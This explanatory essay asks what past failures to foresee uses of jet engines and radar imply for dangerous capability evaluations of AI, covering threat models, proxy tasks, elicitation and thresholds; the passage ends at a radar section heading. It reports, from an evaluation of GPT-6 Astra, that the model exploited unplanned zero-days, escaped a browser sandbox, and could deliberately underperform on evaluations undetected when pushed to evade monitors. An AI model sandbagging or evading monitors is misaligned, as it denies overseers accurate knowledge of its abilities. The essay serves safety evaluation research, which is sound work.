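# What past failures to foresee the uses of new technologies imply for dangerous capability evaluations of AI

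## What do dangerous capability evaluations test, and what can they miss?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and sometimes during training. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

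Most of these tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The history of technology gives a reason to worry about the others, because people who examined early jet engines, radar, tanks and aircraft carriers often understood how the device worked but missed important uses of it. A use here means a purpose that someone achieves with a technology, not what the device physically does, and a use is unforeseen if nobody had identified it when the technology was assessed. If AI models also have unforeseen uses, and some are dangerous, a model could pass every test its developer sets and still do great harm. How far the old cases support that worry depends partly on how the tests work.

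### From threat model to decision

An evaluation has six steps: threat model, capability, proxy task, elicitation, threshold and decision. OpenAI went through all six when it evaluated whether GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, could help someone find and exploit flaws in software.

A threat model is a written account of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two. In one, malicious people use the model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) against well-defended critical systems, or have it carry out a whole attack. In the other, the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised.

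Evaluators next ask what capabilities a model would need for those accounts to come true. Both of OpenAI's pathways depend on much the same ability to find a "zero-day" (a flaw still unknown to the software's maintainers) and turn it into a working exploit.

Evaluators can't responsibly test this on a real bank or hospital, so they use a proxy task, a safer exercise that requires the same capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of several proxies OpenAI used, in which the model has to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because write-ups of the vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious and only recently published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of the exercise. In a further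 round led by human experts, the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, using an attack that only required opening a single web page file.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a proxy task in which models try to break into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute set the goal but left the models to find their own way in, so the test could reveal a method of attack that its designers had not imagined, but not an unforeseen purpose.

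Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out the best a model can do. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its test. OpenAI reported benchmark scores for a version of Astra with access to advanced cyber functions that ordinary customers do not get. Its post gives little detail about other parts of the elicitation, such as how OpenAI prompted the model or how many attempts it allowed. These details hardly matter when a model succeeds, since a working exploit proves that the model can write one, but if a model failed, outsiders would need them to judge whether it lacked the ability or had been poorly elicited.

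The threshold is the level of capability at which the developer has said it will act. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, according to the definition reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary. It is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. No benchmark score translates directly into either definition, so deciding whether a model meets one takes judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that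 Astra had reached that level.

A positive result changed the terms of Astra's release but did not prevent it. In August, OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released Astra in September with new monitoring, and at first only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more often. On a set of attempts to talk the model into disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

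Developers have tied results to decisions in other ways. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Claude's maker Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

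### Which harms are on the lists

Everything downstream depends on which harms enter at the first step, and the developers publish their lists.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also added several "research" categories, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), include whether a model can conceal its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. In September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

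Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still Anthropic's current version in early December. Its thresholds include these:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
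- AI that people rely on heavily, with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe.
- AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

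These lists overlap a good deal, and they change over time. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The three tracked categories of 2025 do not include it, but the document written for regulators in 2026 includes something close to it, called "harmful manipulation". A danger can also be on a list and have no test. Anthropic's threshold on automated research names several fields, but for now its evaluations cover only AI research, partly because Anthropic finds that field easier to assess. The standard for AI research is fairly exact. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

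According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable to get onto the company's list. These criteria are sensible for a company that has to decide where to spend its effort, but a use that nobody has thought of cannot meet them, because nobody has yet judged it plausible or worked out how to measure it. The 2023 version of the framework did provide for a separate process to identify "unknown unknowns".

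### Four ways to miss a danger

A clean result, where evaluators find no capability above the threshold, can be wrong for four different reasons. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues conceded some form of all four in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which set out much of the original case for these tests. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

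Evaluations can miss a dangerous use because nobody thought to test for it. Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "unknown threat models" and called it "difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk". They wanted evaluations to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, but expected that users might still find new applications after release. They asked developers to watch for these and write new tests in response. Nobody can give a current example of a use that no one has foreseen, so the evidence has to come from technologies whose uses are already known.

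Even when evaluators test for the right use, they may fail to draw out the model's best performance, so it scores below what it can do. This is called under-elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when they prompted it to reason step by step before answering. A test run before that discovery would have understated the model's ability.

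A test can also be accurate when it is run and out of date a year later. Developers keep training a model after its release and connect it to new tools, and Shevlane and colleagues noted that a model might even use later models as tools. Better prompting during the test would not have revealed a danger that depended on training or tools that came later.

Finally, a model might underperform on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues treated this as a possibility to guard against. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected.

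The historical cases are mainly evidence about unlisted uses. They also offer some evidence about under-elicitation, because an engineer who judged a jet engine at the wrong speed also failed to see the best it could do. They offer some evidence about later improvement as well, because some devices could not be put to a given use until a second technology was invented. They don't help with deliberate underperformance, because the technologies involved could not fail a test on purpose.

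Confusing these four problems leads to the wrong remedy. Better elicitation would have corrected an early verdict on GPT-3's reasoning, but it does not help with a use that has no test. Retesting every few months catches a model that has improved, but if evaluators repeat the same tests, they will still miss the same uses.

Anthropic treats the completeness of its list of threats as something it has to argue for. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the case about misaligned models on eight claims, the seventh of which is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Because the report states this assumption explicitly, others can challenge it.

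Shevlane and colleagues warn about unknown threat models in two sentences, but they don't indicate how often unlisted uses turn up or how bad they tend to be. They give the warning because a highly capable model might find creative strategies for reaching its goals. The historical cases raise a different worry, because there the creativity came from the pilots, engineers and officers using the devices.

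### Capabilities and applications

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that framing these tests as a search for "dangerous capabilities" is a mistake, because most capabilities can be dangerous when someone applies them in a particular way. This objection bears directly on unforeseen uses. For example, Burden considers exploiting vulnerabilities less a capability than an application of programming skill to a dangerous task. People who defend computer systems use the same skill. Burden also points out that most humans could do a great deal of harm but don't, and argues that it would be more useful to study the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour.

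Shevlane and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They leave "generically useful" capabilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, out of their table of nine dangerous capabilities, but they say these may be relevant to the dangers in the table.

If Burden is right, one consequence is that unforeseen uses are hard to test for. When the danger lies in the application, a list of dangerous capabilities is really a list of applications, which has no natural end. Burden describes the difficulty using a "task-space", the range of ways in which a task can vary. To keep the same coverage, evaluators need exponentially more test items as the number of dimensions grows. If they try *k* settings on each of *d* dimensions, they need *k*^*d* items, so ten settings on six dimensions require a million.

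Evaluators who measured the underlying capability well would not need to list every application. Burden illustrates this with mazes. Knowing that a system solved 80% of a set of mazes is little help in predicting how it will do on the next one, but someone who knows the largest maze it can reliably solve can predict how it will do on mazes it has never seen. Similarly, a reliable finding that a model is poor at programming would be evidence that it is unsuited to any use that requires good programming, including uses nobody has invented yet.

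This method depends on good measurements, and Burden concedes that well-validated tests of specific capabilities are scarce. Shevlane and colleagues observe that the riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities, and that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply the one a model lacks. So even if tests measure a model's capabilities accurately, people may be able to do things with it that it could not do alone. The method also rules out very little for a model that is good at nearly everything, and such models are increasingly the ones of interest.

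### The argument from history

The argument that past failures of foresight should lower confidence in AI evaluations can be set out in six premises and a conclusion.

1. Competent people who examined the jet engine, radar, the tank and the aircraft carrier early on failed to foresee uses that later proved important.
2. They failed for reasons that would have misled most people in their position. They assumed operating conditions (speeds, settings, tools and users) that later changed, or a complementary technology was missing, or armed forces had not yet worked out a doctrine, an agreed way of organising and fighting with the equipment.
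3. Failures of this kind are common when people assess new technologies, and not only in the cases that became famous.
4. The same reasons for failure apply to people who evaluate AI models.
5. A dangerous capability evaluation gives little information about uses outside the threat models behind it.
6. Some of the uses that evaluators fail to list could cause severe harm.

Some models will pass dangerous capability evaluations even though they have a severely harmful use that nobody tested for, and this will happen often enough to matter.

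The argument depends mostly on the words "often enough to matter". The way evaluations work means that they can miss an unlisted use, and Shevlane and colleagues made this point without historical examples such as the jet engine. But the evidence for how often this happens has to come from history, which makes the third premise the most open to challenge. Collecting stories of experts who were caught by surprise means selecting cases by their outcome, which makes surprise look more common than it is.

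The other premises can fail as well. The documents may show that a notorious dismissal was a fair judgment of the machine at the time, which would weaken the first premise. The fourth is weakened by the fact that evaluators can test an AI model on thousands of different tasks in a day, which nobody could do with an aircraft carrier. Burden's hopeful case, if it holds, weakens the fifth. The sixth needs separate support, because an important use is not always harmful, and because a protection built against a listed danger may also stop an unlisted one.

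## Why did experts judge the jet engine useless for aircraft?

A jet engine pushes an aircraft forwards by throwing hot gas backwards. In a turbojet, the type that first succeeded in combat aircraft, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas turns a turbine on its way out. The turbine drives the compressor, and the energy left in the gas produces the jet. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on jet propulsion in January 1930. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, independently arrived at a similar engine a few years later. Von Ohain's engine first flew in August 1939 and Whittle's in May 1941. For most of the two decades before these flights, American specialists who studied jet propulsion concluded that it was not worth developing, and they supported that conclusion with calculations.

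### Buckingham's calculation

In the early 1920s the US Army's Air Service asked the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, to look into jet propulsion. Edgar Buckingham gave the Bureau's answer in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* in March 1922, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aeronautical research body, published it the following year. He wrote that people asked "rather often" whether jets had any chance of practical success, so he calculated the fuel consumption and weight of one of the most obvious schemes.

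Unlike a turbojet, his machine had a piston engine driving a piston compressor, which pumped air into a chamber where fuel burned continuously. The hot gas escaped through a nozzle. He first calculated the fuel needed to compress a pound of air, then how hot the burning gas would get and how fast it would leave. He used the jet's speed to work out the flow of air and fuel needed for each pound of thrust. Finally, he converted this into fuel per unit of useful power at various flying speeds and compared the result with that of an ordinary engine and propeller.

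In "Jet Propulsion for Airplanes" (1923), Edgar Buckingham calculated that a jet would burn about five times as much fuel as a propeller at the highest speeds aircraft had then reached, and about four times as much at 250 mph, the highest speed he thought was in sight. He estimated that the jet's engine and compressor together would weigh at least 50% more than an ordinary aircraft engine of the same power and have about twice as many moving parts. He saw no prospect that "jet propulsion of the sort here considered" would ever be of practical value, "even for military purposes".

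Three assumptions did most to decide this result:

- **Speed.** He based the verdict on 250 mph. His tables ran to 350 mph, where the jet's fuel consumption had already fallen to about three times the propeller's, and he noted that the comparison improved with speed.
- **Air.** He assumed sea-level pressure throughout. He tried air temperatures from −30°F to 90°F, but never the low pressure of high altitude.
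- **Compressor.** He thought the engine would waste too much fuel unless it compressed the air at least sevenfold. The turbine-driven blowers of the day could not do that, so he specified pistons.

He checked how much errors in the quantities he was unsure of would matter. If the compressor were 75% efficient instead of 85%, fuel consumption would change by only 3 or 4%, and doubling the heat lost from the combustion chamber would add about 5%. Neither change altered his verdict, but he didn't make the same check for altitude.

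### Speed and altitude

Propulsive efficiency is the share of the energy an engine adds to the air that goes into pushing the aircraft along. Suppose an engine takes in a mass of air *m* each second, the aircraft flies at speed *V*, and the jet leaves at speed *J* relative to the aircraft. Ignoring the small mass of the fuel, the thrust is *m*(*J* − *V*), so the useful power is *m*(*J* − *V*)*V*. The engine adds kinetic energy to the air at a rate of ½*m*(*J*² − *V*²). Dividing the first by the second gives:

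Propulsive efficiency = 2 / (1 + *J*/*V*)

A 1,500 mph jet is therefore about 29% efficient when the aircraft flies at 250 mph and 50% efficient at 500 mph. A propeller is efficient at low speeds because it pushes back a large mass of air quite slowly, which keeps *J* close to *V*. Buckingham understood this and attributed the jet's low efficiency to its small flow of very fast gas. His jet left at about a mile a second, or 3,600 mph, so by the formula it would be only 13% efficient at 250 mph.

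Flying higher also lets an aircraft go faster without more drag. In October 1935 the consulting engineer Bramson, in *Report on the Whittle System of Aircraft Propulsion (Theoretical Stage)*, checked Whittle's calculations for an aircraft meant to fly at 69,000 feet, where the air is a sixteenth as dense as at sea level. Lift and drag both depend on air density multiplied by the square of the speed. At that height an aircraft has to fly four times as fast to get the same lift, and its drag is then also the same. An aircraft that cruised most economically at 125 mph near the ground would do so at 500 mph at 69,000 feet. For a 2,000-pound aircraft, Bramson put the drag at 111 pounds in both cases.

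Piston engines struggle to keep up their power in the thin air at high altitude. Bramson explained that the blower needed to feed the engine would itself consume too much power, and that the propeller would have to be impracticably large. A jet could work there, and the cold air made it better at turning heat into motion.

On paper, the same design looked hopeless or respectable depending on where it flew. The table gives overall efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful thrust. The first two figures are calculated from Buckingham's fuel rates and his value for the heat in a pound of fuel.

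| Engine | Conditions | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and propeller, as assumed by Buckingham | Sea level | about 19% |
| Jet with piston compressor, from Buckingham | Sea level, 250 mph | about 4.5% |
| Whittle's design, from Bramson | Sea level, 125 mph | 4.5% |
| Whittle's design, from Bramson | 69,000 feet, 500 mph | 17% |

The Whittle figures are predictions, since no engine of his had run by 1935, and some of them were optimistic. The design needed a compressor efficiency of 80%, which Bramson thought probable but "by no means a certainty". He calculated that if the compressor and turbine were each only 60% efficient, overall efficiency would fall to about 9% but high-altitude flight would still be possible, and he recommended going ahead.

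Engineers who considered gas turbines in these years usually pictured them turning a propeller and expected them to match the fuel economy of piston engines. *Missed Opportunities* (Negrel, 1989) reports that a turbine had to run extremely hot to do this, so engineers at Wright Field, the Army's aviation research centre, put off work until metals could withstand 2,500°F. Whittle's design kept the peak gas temperature to about 1,500°F by using far more air than the fuel needed to burn, roughly 70 pounds per pound of fuel by Bramson's figures. Buckingham had assumed 15 pounds and rejected extra air as inefficient. The cooler gas also left the engine more slowly, at about 1,580 mph, which suited the aircraft better.

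Whittle (1945) gave three reasons why a gas turbine would do better in flight than on the ground. Air at high altitude is cold, the aircraft's forward speed does some of the compressing, and the turbine has to extract only enough energy to drive the compressor. The benefit of forward speed depended heavily on the flight conditions. Buckingham had found that this compression would save less than 2% of the fuel, even at 350 mph. In Bramson's example, at 500 mph in cold, thin air, it raised the pressure of the incoming air by almost half before the air reached the compressor.

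Historians disagree about why Whittle and von Ohain saw that the jet engine could power aircraft. Edward Constant, in his history of the turbojet, credits aerodynamics, because people who understood high-speed airflow could tell that propellers would soon limit aircraft speed. Dawson (1991), in *Engines and Innovation*, finds little evidence that this concern guided either inventor. She argues that neither had been trained in the tradition of car and aircraft engines, so both could look from the start for an engine suited to flight. Her account fits Whittle's three reasons well, since all of them concern what happens to a turbine in flight.

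### Langley and the ducted fan

According to Hansen (1987), in *Exploring Unknown Technology*, NACA's main laboratory, Langley in Virginia, adopted the 1923 conclusion as its own. That conclusion covered only one arrangement of pistons and nozzle, but it came to be treated as a verdict on jet propulsion in general. Hansen himself leaves out the qualifier "of the sort here considered" when he quotes it. He also says that Buckingham assumed heavy industrial turbines, although the compressor in the original report ran on pistons.

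Buckingham had left one possibility open, writing that any experiments should be on "thrust augmenters", rings around the jet that would draw in extra air and so move a larger mass more slowly. Eastman Jacobs and James Shoemaker tested such rings at Langley in 1926 and 1927. The rings increased thrust, but not by enough to justify their size and weight.

In 1928 Langley reviewed a proposal for a gas-turbine jet from Sidney Vaughn, a naval supply officer at Pearl Harbor. Two of the laboratory's engine specialists rejected it as too heavy and inefficient. Jacobs, who worked on aerodynamics, suggested some simple tests. Henry Reid, who ran the laboratory, sided with the engine specialists, but he allowed that jets might have an advantage in "very high-speed military airplanes". The use he treated as an exception turned out to be the one that mattered most. His decision was defensible at the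 time, because American airlines were working towards reliable flight at 100 to 200 mph, and a jet needed about 500 mph at 30,000 feet.

By the late 1930s fast aircraft were getting much closer to those conditions. At high speed, air compressing around the propeller blades was also beginning to raise their drag and reduce their lift. Buckingham had assumed that propellers were 70% efficient at any flying speed, which was reasonable in 1922. In January 1939 Jacobs ordered a re-examination of the old report, and Albert Sherman, an engineer on his staff, redid the calculations for speeds of around 500 mph. Six Langley engineers met to discuss the results in April 1940 and agreed that jets now seemed to offer high power with little machinery, reversing a verdict that had lasted 17 years.

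Langley then built a ducted fan instead of a turbojet. An ordinary piston engine turned a fan inside a tube, fuel burned in the air behind the fan, and the hot gas left through a nozzle. The Italian engineer Secondo Campini had worked on a similar system in the 1930s. Langley's design was attractive because engineers could modify an engine they already trusted, and a pilot could use the jet for take-off or a burst of speed in combat, then cruise on the propeller to save fuel.

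Langley's researchers did not know they had a better option in Whittle's engine, because the British had insisted on strict secrecy. General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, found out about the engine on a visit to England in April 1941 and arranged for General Electric to copy it. Langley carried on with its own test rig, the Jeep, which burned three gallons of petrol a second. In October 1942 the Jeep failed in a demonstration for a visiting committee, about two weeks after an American aircraft with copies of Whittle's engine had flown in California. The Army and Navy turned down Langley's proposal for a research aircraft in March 1943, mainly because of its weight and fuel consumption.

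Hansen attributes the failure to what Langley did not know about turbojets, which explains why the work went on so long but not why it started. Jacobs and his colleagues had corrected the old assumption about speed but kept the one about turbines. They had considered driving their compressor with a gas turbine, but decided that the materials and airflow problems were too hard and the extra machinery too heavy.

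### The committee of 1940

The experts' dismissal of the jet engine is a less clear-cut misjudgment than its fame suggests. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg writes that a National Academy of Sciences committee judged gas turbines quite impractical for aircraft in 1940 because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg uses the case to illustrate how experts fail to anticipate later improvements.

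The Navy had asked the committee whether gas turbines could drive ships. According to *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, by two naval officers (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950), the question arose after an enthusiastic account of Swiss turbines reached the Navy in 1938. The committee studied it for almost two years, and its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), went to the Secretary of the Navy on 10 June. The committee recommended a naval gas-turbine programme, and the Navy ordered its first experimental unit that December.

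The committee usually cited as having rejected the gas turbine was recommending that the Navy build one. At 15 pounds per horsepower, a gas turbine would have been competitive at sea, since Simpson and Sawyer put the weight of a destroyer's steam machinery at about 16. The committee may well have dismissed the gas turbine for aircraft, and if so it was badly wrong about how light a turbine could be.

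The 0.4-pound figure also needs care, because a jet's horsepower depends on its speed. Whittle's first flight engine weighed 623 pounds and gave 850 pounds of thrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982). At the 334 mph its aircraft reached, that thrust delivers about 760 horsepower, so the engine weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg's source must have counted horsepower differently. By either figure, the engine weighed far less than 15 pounds per horsepower, and somewhat less per horsepower than the piston engines of the day.

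### Was this a failure to foresee a use?

An expert can wrongly say that a new machine won't work, underestimate how well it will do a job they have considered, or fail to think of a job it turns out to be good for. Only the last of these is a failure to foresee a use, and the jet engine is mostly not an example of it, since everyone who rejected it knew it was for propelling aircraft.

Buckingham thought his machine would do the propeller's job badly, but he did not deny that someone could build it. The committee of 1940, if it did rule out aircraft, did so because of weight. In the mid-1930s Vladimir Pavlecka, an engineer at the aircraft maker Douglas, proposed a gas turbine. Douglas sent his idea to the engine company Pratt & Whitney, which passed it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the engineers at both places agreed that the engine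 would not work, and that it would have no use even if it did.

Britain's Air Ministry came closer to simply misjudging how useful Whittle's engine could be. In 1936 it decided that the engine would never have military value, but let him spend six hours a week on it. The US Navy had a practical objection, based on the ships it already had. When Pavlecka presented his engine in 1940, an officer asked how the Navy was supposed to fly fire-spitting aircraft from wooden decks.

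The assumption about speed obscured one use for the jet. A 500 mph fighter can do things that a 250 mph one cannot, however much fuel it burns. Buckingham came close to seeing this when he remarked that very poor fuel economy might be tolerable "for short flights" if the jet had no other drawbacks. A fighter defending its own territory makes short flights. He set the idea aside because he expected the machinery to be so heavy, and he expected that because he assumed it would use pistons.

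The first British jet supported his view that high fuel use mattered less on short flights. It flew far below 69,000 feet and reached only 338 mph, but at low altitude it was faster than Britain's best fighter. For a fighter, a light engine and high speed justified wasting a good deal of fuel. The experts had compared engines mainly on fuel per unit of power, a measure that reflected the needs of one kind of flying.

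The case is therefore better evidence for the risk of considering too few operating conditions than for the risk of overlooking uses. Extending his own tables to 500 mph and to thinner air would have helped Buckingham more than a longer list of uses. The closest parallel in AI evaluation is under-elicitation.

### After the first flights

Even after working jets had shown that the engine was feasible, people disagreed about what to do with it. British enthusiasts told Arnold in 1941 that piston engines would vanish from fighters within ten years and from all aircraft within fifteen. He wrote that October that he was "enthusiastic" but "not super-enthusiastic", because he had seen too many inventions that were supposed to revolutionise everything. He expected jets to reach very high power more easily than ordinary engines, but he did not think America was ready to develop them on the same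 scale. No American jet fighter saw combat in the Second World War.

Jacobs found a different problem when he visited Britain in 1943. He complained that both countries were putting the new engines into more or less conventional aircraft, and he wanted designs built around what the engines could do. Hansen's account supports him: jet engines alone would have raised top speeds from 350 to 450 mph to about 450 to 550 mph, and going faster required complementary advances such as swept-back wings. The German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann had suggested swept wings for very fast aircraft in 1935, but according to Dawson, engine makers and aerodynamicists in that decade did not see how their fields fitted together.

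In Germany the argument was over the role of the Messerschmitt Me 262, which first flew on jet power in July 1942. It could reach about 540 mph, some 70 mph more than the best conventional Allied fighters. Hitler ordered its makers to turn it from a fighter into a bomber, and later reversed the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine says this delayed full production until the autumn of 1944. But the order can't account for the whole delay, because the aircraft's engines reached full production only in March 1944, after Junkers had redesigned them to do without scarce nickel and cobalt. The dispute was over which of two familiar uses of aircraft, fighting or bombing, should take priority.

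Britain's Gloster Meteor did acquire a use that nobody could have listed when Gloster began designing it in 1940. British squadrons started receiving the aircraft in July 1944 and used it against Germany's V-1s, pilotless flying bombs that had not existed in 1940. As a fast interceptor, the Meteor happened to suit this new task.

The people behind the jet engine had airliners in mind early. Bramson described the aim of Whittle's work as "practical stratospheric transport", with passengers in a sealed cabin, and he expected ranges of 5,000 miles or more. Others doubted the cost. In 1946 Commercial Motor's *The Gas Turbine* reported the view that jets became practicable only at about 450 mph and above 35,000 feet, and that propellers were better below that. The jet airliners that entered service in the 1950s cruised at about that speed and height.

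## What did the first observers of radar fail to see?

Radar's early history is more complicated than that of the jet engine, whose critics all knew what it was for. Some engineers noticed the physical effect behind radar while working on something else and treated it as a nuisance. Others saw a use immediately but could not interest the people who would have had to fund it.

A radar transmitter sends out radio waves. When they reach a conducting object, such as a ship's hull or an aircraft's wing, they create electric currents in it, and those currents send out waves of their own. A receiver that picks up this echo shows only that something is there. To find how far away it is, operators send short pulses and time the echo. The waves travel at about 300,000 km a second, so an echo that arrives after a thousandth of a second has covered 300 km out and back, and the object is 150 km away.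 Operators find the direction by sending the waves in a narrow beam or by comparing the signals at two or more antennas. To send a fighter to meet a bomber, they need the bomber's position, course and speed. Range and direction together give the position, and several positions in a row give the course and speed.

### A ship detector in 1904

Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves. In April 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer, a 22-year-old German technician, applied for a patent on a device that used this effect to stop ships colliding in fog. Bauer (2005), in *Christian Hülsmeyer and about the early days of radar inventions*, reconstructed what happened next, largely from the archives of the Holland America Line, a Dutch shipping company.

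Hülsmeyer gave his first known public demonstration on 17 May 1904 in the courtyard of a Cologne hotel. The audience included engineers from two Bremen shipping companies. When radio waves bounced off a gate about ten metres away, the receiver lit a lamp and set off a few cartridges. On 9 June he showed the device to technical experts from the main Atlantic shipping lines on a small steamer in Rotterdam harbour. It responded every time a vessel passed. According to the minutes of their conference, the trial, though limited and done with unfinished equipment, "proved that the principle of the inventor is correct". Dutch newspapers wrote that the invention might matter in future wars.

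The Holland America Line agreed to help with a second trial in more open water. The trial, held at the Hook of Holland, probably that autumn, failed. When the shipping lines met again in June 1905, a delegate reported that the principle itself had proved wrong. The German radio company Telefunken returned Hülsmeyer's patent papers, saying it had no use for the invention, and he dissolved his company that October.

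The device had serious faults. Its spark transmitter scattered energy over a wide band of frequencies, and its receiver could not be tuned to any one of them. The detector, called a coherer, began to conduct electricity when a radio signal arrived, but it could not distinguish an echo from a signal sent by a nearby coastal station or one coming directly from Hülsmeyer's own transmitter. Colin, who analysed the design, estimates that the separation between the two antennas weakened the direct signal by at most 20 decibels, a factor of 100 in power, and finds it hard to establish that the device detected echoes at all. Something other than an echo may have set it off in Rotterdam.

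Hülsmeyer also had no way to time an echo. He proposed tilting the antenna until the echo was strongest and calculating the distance from the angle, but the Rotterdam device did not even do this. The Holland America Line soon began leasing equipment that let ships hear underwater bells more than ten miles away.

The shipping companies were therefore right not to buy the device, but the delegate was wrong to call the principle an error. The failed trial used a weak transmitter and a crude detector, so it provided very little evidence of what better ones could do.

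### Washington in 1922 and 1930

Two American naval engineers, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, came across the effect by accident in September 1922. *New Eye for the Navy* (Allison, 1981), the official history of radar at the Naval Research Laboratory, says they were testing high-frequency radio as a new way to send messages, with the receiver across the Potomac from the transmitter. As a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, came up the river, the signal began to fade slowly in and out because the waves reflected off the ship alternately strengthened and weakened those arriving directly.

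Within days Taylor wrote to the Navy's Bureau of Engineering. He suggested that destroyers spaced miles apart in a line could immediately detect an enemy ship passing between any two of them, even in fog, darkness or smoke. He said he did not know whether this was practical, but asked for support to investigate. The Bureau never replied. Stanford Hooper, who ran its radio division, later explained that the Bureau had lacked a suitable tube for generating short waves and had little money.

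Allison thinks the decision may have been justified. High-frequency radio was immature, and a clumsy early set might have put the Navy off better ones later. Taylor and Young had seen the effect with their stations only half a mile apart, and it did not show an object's range or direction. These are good reasons not to order equipment, but weaker reasons to ignore a request for more research. Taylor did not press the request, and the two men dropped the idea for eight years.

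By 1930 both worked at the Naval Research Laboratory. On 24 June that year, their colleague Lawrence Hyland was measuring radio beams meant to guide aircraft when he noticed his meter jumping whenever a plane flew by. Taylor's group experimented for several months, then sent the Bureau a report. In January 1931 the Bureau this time approved a project, but it provided no money for new staff, and nobody worked on the project full time. Even so, by July 1932 the laboratory had sometimes detected aircraft nearly 50 miles from the transmitter.

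The Bureau also objected, reasonably, that this system worked only when the transmitter and receiver were far apart, so it would not fit on a ship. The laboratory realised it might suit the Army better, and in January 1932 the Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Secretary of War suggesting a network of transmitters and receivers around a defended area.

There was also a failure of imagination. Captain Edgar Oberlin, the laboratory's director, complained in 1931 that the Bureau mainly emphasized "radio as a means of communication". Hooper later admitted that he and his colleagues did not at first see how important radar was.

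The laboratory's own engineers also failed at first to see that radio pulses could be used to detect aircraft. In the mid-1920s Young and a colleague had built equipment that two physicists, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, used to measure the height of the ionosphere, the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere. Breit and Tuve sent up radio pulses and timed the echoes, which is how radar measures range. Yet the laboratory first tried to detect aircraft with continuous waves, and it kept using them until early 1934. Young later said that nobody had thought of using much shorter pulses to get echoes from much smaller objects.

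According to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, even an early 1934 demonstration using continuous waves helped persuade a congressional subcommittee to grant the laboratory special funds. That December Robert Page, one of its engineers, tested a pulse set on a small plane flying up and down the Potomac. He found echoes, but only when the plane was so close that anyone could have seen or heard it more easily. His superiors were interested in whether the echoes existed at all, not in whether the set could outperform a lookout, and they let him continue.

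### From death ray to detection

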